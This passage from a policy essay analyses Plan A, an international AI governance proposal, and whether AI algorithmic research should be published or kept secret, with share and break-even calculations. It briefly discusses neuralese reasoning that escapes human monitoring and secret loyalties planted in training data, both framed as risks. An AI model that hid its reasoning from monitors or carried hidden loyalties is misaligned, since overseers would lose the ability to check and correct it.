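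One commenter on that reply would rather have a model's weights than its code and data, because more of today's inspection techniques work from weights alone. The authors oppose releasing weights because a covert project could abuse them more easily than it could abuse code. Removing a finished model's safety training takes far less computing power than training a new model from a public recipe.

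Outsiders' analyses would improve regulation only if governments acted on them. A critic on the forum LessWrong welcomed public knowledge of how companies train AI, but objected that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In the scenario, countries ban a practice if most of them, weighted by bargaining power, agree that it is unsafe. One of the plan's authors at the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose. The author thought transparency and a credible threat against cheats would be a significant improvement even if governments had to improvise case by case.

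Openness may improve regulation, but it should get only limited credit for this. If the United States and China disagree about a newly published method, more evidence may not settle the argument, and a covert project can start using the method while they negotiate.

### Drawbacks the authors concede

Plan A predicts that openness would discourage some safety research. A test that shows a model misbehaving makes the model's developer look bad, so a company that can't keep the result private might not run the test. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and other companies would see the result. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring certain tests, but companies would still have little reason to invent new ones.

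They also expect strong opposition. The leading companies' secret methods are their main advantage over competitors, and governments dislike giving useful information to rivals. Cotra points out that the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. Company staff may be more divided than their employers. For example, *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying he loved the push for transparency.

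A commenter on *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* thought that companies would use their influence over governments to obstruct the openness rule or cheat. A co-author replied that total research transparency is the best option, but that Plan A could also work with filtered transparency. Governments could therefore reject full publication and still adopt the rest of the deal.

### Whether openness would slow discovery

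Publication lets a covert project inherit a larger share of algorithmic progress, but it might also slow that progress. Companies race to find better methods partly because they can keep them secret. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* concedes that openness would "neuter commercial incentives" to develop new algorithms, and calls this an advantage.

One example is neuralese, a way for a model to reason in internal numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in text because people can monitor it. But a company that expects its rivals to develop neuralese has a reason to develop it first. If all research were public, the company would see that nobody else was working on neuralese and would know that rivals could copy any advantage it gained.

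This incentive hasn't yet led the main companies to adopt neuralese. Cotra reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all told METR they did not use such designs. Their answers covered the models they had built, not what their researchers were exploring.

For a covert project to inherit no more under total research transparency than under filtered transparency, the frontier's gain would have to shrink enough to offset the larger share:

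G_open^0.67 = G_filtered^0.47

log(G_open) / log(G_filtered) = 0.47 / 0.67 = 0.70

Openness would therefore have to cut progress by 30% on a logarithmic scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates of the current pace, ranging from just under threefold to fourfold a year. A 30% cut would slow threefold progress to about 2.2-fold a year, and fourfold progress to about 2.6-fold. Matching algorithmic security would take a 79% cut, leaving progress of about 1.3-fold a year.

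The required cut is sensitive to the shares, which are themselves guesses:

| Share with publication | Share without publication | Cut in logarithmic progress needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.60 | 10% |
| 0.67 | 0.47 | 30% |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 48% |
| 0.67 | 0.14 | 79% |

If engineers who go home at night already take with them most of what publication would reveal, as in the top row, openness would be the safer choice even if it had only a weak effect on incentives.

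#### Evidence for a cut of that size

The best historical comparison is with the years when AI companies published freely. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, points out that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. Epoch AI estimates, mostly from models of this open period, that the computing power needed for a given result halved about every eight months. In 2025, after the leading companies had become more secretive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which means the computing power needed was halving every six months.

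On those figures, logarithmic progress was 25% slower in the open period, close to the 30% required. But the two estimates come from different methods, and companies were spending far more on research by 2025, which alone could have made progress faster. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether openness slows progress, or by how much.

Some developers keep innovating without secrecy. DeepSeek published its GRPO training method and its more efficient form of attention, and released the weights of the models that used them. But DeepSeek was trying to catch up, so it had less to lose from publishing than a leader would. A leader required to publish might still want more efficient methods, because they would lower its own costs even if competitors copied them within weeks.

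Sharing also helps researchers build on each other's work. In the wartime study by Iaria and colleagues, scientists who lost access to foreign research produced about 30% less. If ending corporate secrecy had the reverse effect, output would rise by about 43%. The loss of commercial incentives would then have to halve research progress to produce an overall cut of 30% (0.70/1.43 = 0.49). AI companies already learn a good deal about each other's methods, so the benefit from sharing would probably be smaller, but it would still offset some of the progress lost to weaker incentives.

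Researchers who don't depend on secret methods for their income would also continue their research. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used to develop each innovation. The analysis suggests that even a limit as strict as eight H100 chips is unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically on its own. Many universities could afford that much hardware, and academics gain credit by publishing, so a rule that removed the profit from discovery would leave their motives mostly unchanged.

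A 30% cut is therefore plausible but unproven, and a 79% cut from openness alone seems very unlikely. Plan A calls the effect on incentives a second layer of defence. The main layer is direct regulation of algorithmic progress, which could also exist under filtered transparency. If regulators kept algorithmic gains at the frontier small under both rules, publication would help a covert project little, and the effect on incentives would hardly matter.

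#### Slower progress and a smaller lead

The break-even calculation compares how much the covert project inherits, but a government might care more about how far the project is behind the frontier. The project inherits a factor of about 8.7 whether the frontier gains a factor of 100 under filtered transparency or 25 under total transparency. But its methods are 11.5 times less efficient than the frontier's under filtered transparency, and only about 2.9 times less efficient under total transparency.

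Under openness, the declared projects would need about 61% more logarithmic progress to keep the same lead in efficiency (0.53/0.33 = 1.61), so slower progress would shrink their lead further. Plan A avoids this by using extra chips to make up for the missing algorithmic progress. If the declared projects reach the same effective compute either way, their lead depends on the factor the covert project inherits, and a 30% cut is again enough. The incentive argument is therefore much stronger when computing power is also growing.

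The comparison also depends on the project's own research. Suppose the project would achieve a tenfold gain on its own, and that access to publications raised the logarithm of that gain by 43%, again reversing the wartime result. If the frontier gained a factor of 100 under filtered transparency, openness would have to cut the frontier's progress by about 62% instead of 30%. The 62% figure is probably an upper limit, since a project under filtered transparency would still learn something from leaks and redacted reports.

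### Keeping discoveries from spreading

Some critics would rather stop researchers from sharing new methods. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario wanted the government to treat machine learning advances somewhat as it has treated military radar since the Second World War. Only researchers with a security clearance would learn about them, and passing them on would be a serious crime. Chinese officials and researchers would work inside American laboratories, and Americans inside Chinese ones, so each country could still see what the other was doing.

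The commenter feared an algorithm that would make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and quoted the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes thinks the bottleneck to human-level AI is the work of researchers who experiment on toy models and post their results online. He expects that once they have found and developed the right paradigm, tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence from scratch. If this is right, controls on giant data centres would come too late, and publishing a single paper could matter more than years of chip monitoring.

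Lukas Finnveden replied to the commenter that if Washington and Beijing both knew the efficient algorithm, each could run many superintelligent AIs without the other noticing. Sharing the secret would therefore work only if both governments were so worried about losing control of AI that they would hold back even if they couldn't check on each other. Finnveden considered this possible but much harder to achieve than agreement to the original deal.

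A covert project run by either government would inherit almost all the progress from such a discovery, whether or not anyone published it. Restricting publication would protect against other states and private groups, but not against the two governments best able to build a large covert project. The commenter accepted that sharing the algorithm only between the two governments would still be very dangerous, and said the main benefit of restrictions was delaying its discovery.

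A delay is a benefit, particularly if alignment researchers can use the time. But restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases, as one of the scenario's authors replied. The author was open to stricter rules if governments had the will to adopt them and could limit the damage. Unilateral secrecy also encourages other countries to invest more in their own research, as the commenter acknowledged.

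### Restricting the research itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence, proposes restricting some AI research as well as training. Its draft agreement, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

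One of their three reasons for including research is that if the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, inspectors have to find clusters a third as large each year to provide the same protection. Their draft allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. After two and a half years of threefold progress, a single H100 could do the work that originally took all 16.

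Progress can also jump without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Someone might develop a new paradigm that needs far less computing power, which would make limits based on chips ineffective.

Two studies of past innovations lend some support to this reasoning. Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI draft, found that limits on chips alone would probably leave much algorithmic progress intact. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and argues that governments need ways to understand and perhaps guide algorithmic research, in addition to controlling hardware. Neither study shows that a ban on research would work.

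Verification would be the hard part. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so intelligence agencies could interview them and rely on whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. A government could still hide a small group of theorists more easily than a data centre, and inspectors would have no published work to compare with theirs.

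The draft has major drawbacks. It would delay beneficial AI systems, and its monitoring of researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no other way to prevent superintelligence.

A working ban on research would hold the frontier's gain close to 1, leaving a covert project almost no new progress to inherit, whatever its share. A ban is therefore most attractive if that share would be high, say above 0.9, under every realistic publication rule. If filtered transparency could hold the share to 0.2, governments could protect most new methods and still allow the research.

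### The dry tinder objection

Plan A holds back algorithmic progress while allowing computing power to grow. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that this growth would make an intelligence explosion faster if the deal broke down. The declared projects would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the added computing power could take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040.

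Companies could research algorithms that regulators consider too dangerous to use, as long as they published them. This would add to the danger, because a project that broke the agreement could then use all the banned methods at once. If it was a declared project, it would already have the chips and many of the sealed datasets, so a low inherited share would provide no protection against it.

Plan A proposes to deter cheating through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States and China would place their data centres where the other could destroy them, and each would do so if it caught the other cheating. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own computers as well. Once robots and chip factories were also within the other side's reach, it would lose most of its economy too, so it might prefer to start racing instead.

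The alternative is to stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Davidson leans towards starting this way because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres. He accepts, though, that algorithms would then leak to covert projects.

The best publication rule depends on which of the two approaches a government follows. Moving from filtered to total transparency makes a covert project about 1.3 times as efficient if regulators allow a fourfold algorithmic gain and rely on chips for the rest, and about four times as efficient if algorithms improve 1,000-fold. A government that followed Davidson's approach would have more reason to keep research secret, unless it could show that a covert project would inherit only a small share of algorithmic progress even with publication.

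### Rules between secrecy and full publication

A government could decide how much extra efficiency it was willing to give a covert project, and work back to a limit on the inherited share. If it would accept at most a doubling, publication could raise the share by no more than

log(2) / log(G)

| Frontier's efficiency gain (G) | Largest acceptable increase in the share |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
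| 32 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.15 |

By this standard, immediate publication is acceptable up to a frontier gain of 32 if the alternative is filtered transparency, which would reduce the leaked share by 0.20. At a gain of 100, publication would be acceptable only if its leaked share were below about 0.62. If algorithmic security were a realistic alternative, publication would already fail the standard at a gain of 4, because security would reduce the share by 0.53. The limit of a doubling is only an example, and a government that expected more from public scrutiny could accept a larger increase.

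#### Delayed publication

Companies could keep each method inside the security boundary for a fixed time and then publish it. With steady progress, the inherited share after T years would be

s = 0.67 − (0.67 − s₀) × δ/T

where δ is the delay in years and s₀ is the share that leaks while the method is still secret. With a one-year delay and filtered transparency in the meantime (s₀ = 0.47), the share would be 0.60 after three years and 0.65 after ten. With algorithmic security in the meantime (s₀ = 0.14), it would be 0.49 and 0.62.

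The delay sets the project back by a fixed amount of time, so its effect on the share shrinks over time. One year under filtered transparency would set the project back less than four months, and one year under algorithmic security about nine and a half months. If methods improve threefold to fourfold a year, the project would be about 1.3 times less efficient in the first case and around two times less efficient in the second.

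Delay is therefore most useful when little leaks before publication (s₀ below about 0.2) and most of the gain transfers afterwards. When s₀ is 0.47, delay achieves little. Delay would also weaken the main benefit of openness, since outsiders would be examining last year's methods while regulators decided about this year's model. A government could reduce this problem by requiring immediate publication of safety tests and general descriptions of each model, and delaying only the training code.

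#### Withholding the most valuable methods

Another option is to publish most research but keep a few important discoveries secret. IFP recommends that today's companies do this voluntarily. They would share industry-wide measurements, such as how capability improves with more reinforcement learning, because most leading companies in the United States and China probably know these already. They could withhold breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. The law would require them to disclose only information about managing risks.

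Under Plan A, a selective rule could protect more than a general one. Suppose that 30% of logarithmic progress came from a few methods that a covert project could copy in full. If those methods were sealed as tightly as under algorithmic security and only about a fifth of their value leaked, the overall share would fall from 0.67 to 0.43. That is lower than the estimate for filtered transparency, even though the other 70% of progress would be public. If the researchers went home and about 70% of the methods' value leaked, the share would fall only to 0.58.

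This rule would work well if the share is close to 1 for a few big discoveries and much lower for everything else. It would do little if progress came from hundreds of small improvements. Reviewers would also have to recognise an important discovery before it spread, and a covert project might learn where to look from a gap in the public logs.

The most valuable methods may also be the ones that most need public scrutiny. The AI Futures Project's scenario, for example, includes a design that learns on the job. Existing safety cases depend on testing a model before release, so continued learning afterwards would undermine them. Keeping the design secret would deny it to covert projects, but also to most of the people who might explain why it was unsafe.

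#### Steering research

Regulators could instead leave publication alone and, as *AI 2040* recommends, steer companies towards methods that spread poorly. If half of all progress moved to areas where a covert project would inherit a share of only 0.2, and the share for the rest stayed at 0.67, the overall share would fall to about 0.44. This would protect slightly more progress than filtered transparency without hiding any research.

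Forethought points out that software designed together with its chips would run very inefficiently on a covert project's hardware. In the experiments for *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, scale-dependent methods made small models worse but did better as the models grew. A covert project that tested these methods only on small models might wrongly conclude that they didn't work.

Steering companies towards less portable kinds of progress is most useful when the share inherited under publication is high, around 0.67 or more, because there is then more progress that could be shifted. Steering would achieve less if sealed data already kept the share below 0.4. Steering companies towards larger secret datasets would also be risky, because secret loyalties would be harder to find.

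Regulators would have to be careful about what counts as large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the innovations that helped DeepSeek-V3 most work best at scale. That model's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Plan A's hypothetical covert project, with 500,000 H100-equivalents, could complete the same run in about six hours. Only methods that continue to improve well beyond the size of a covert training run would give much protection, and regulators would have to identify them before companies published the results.
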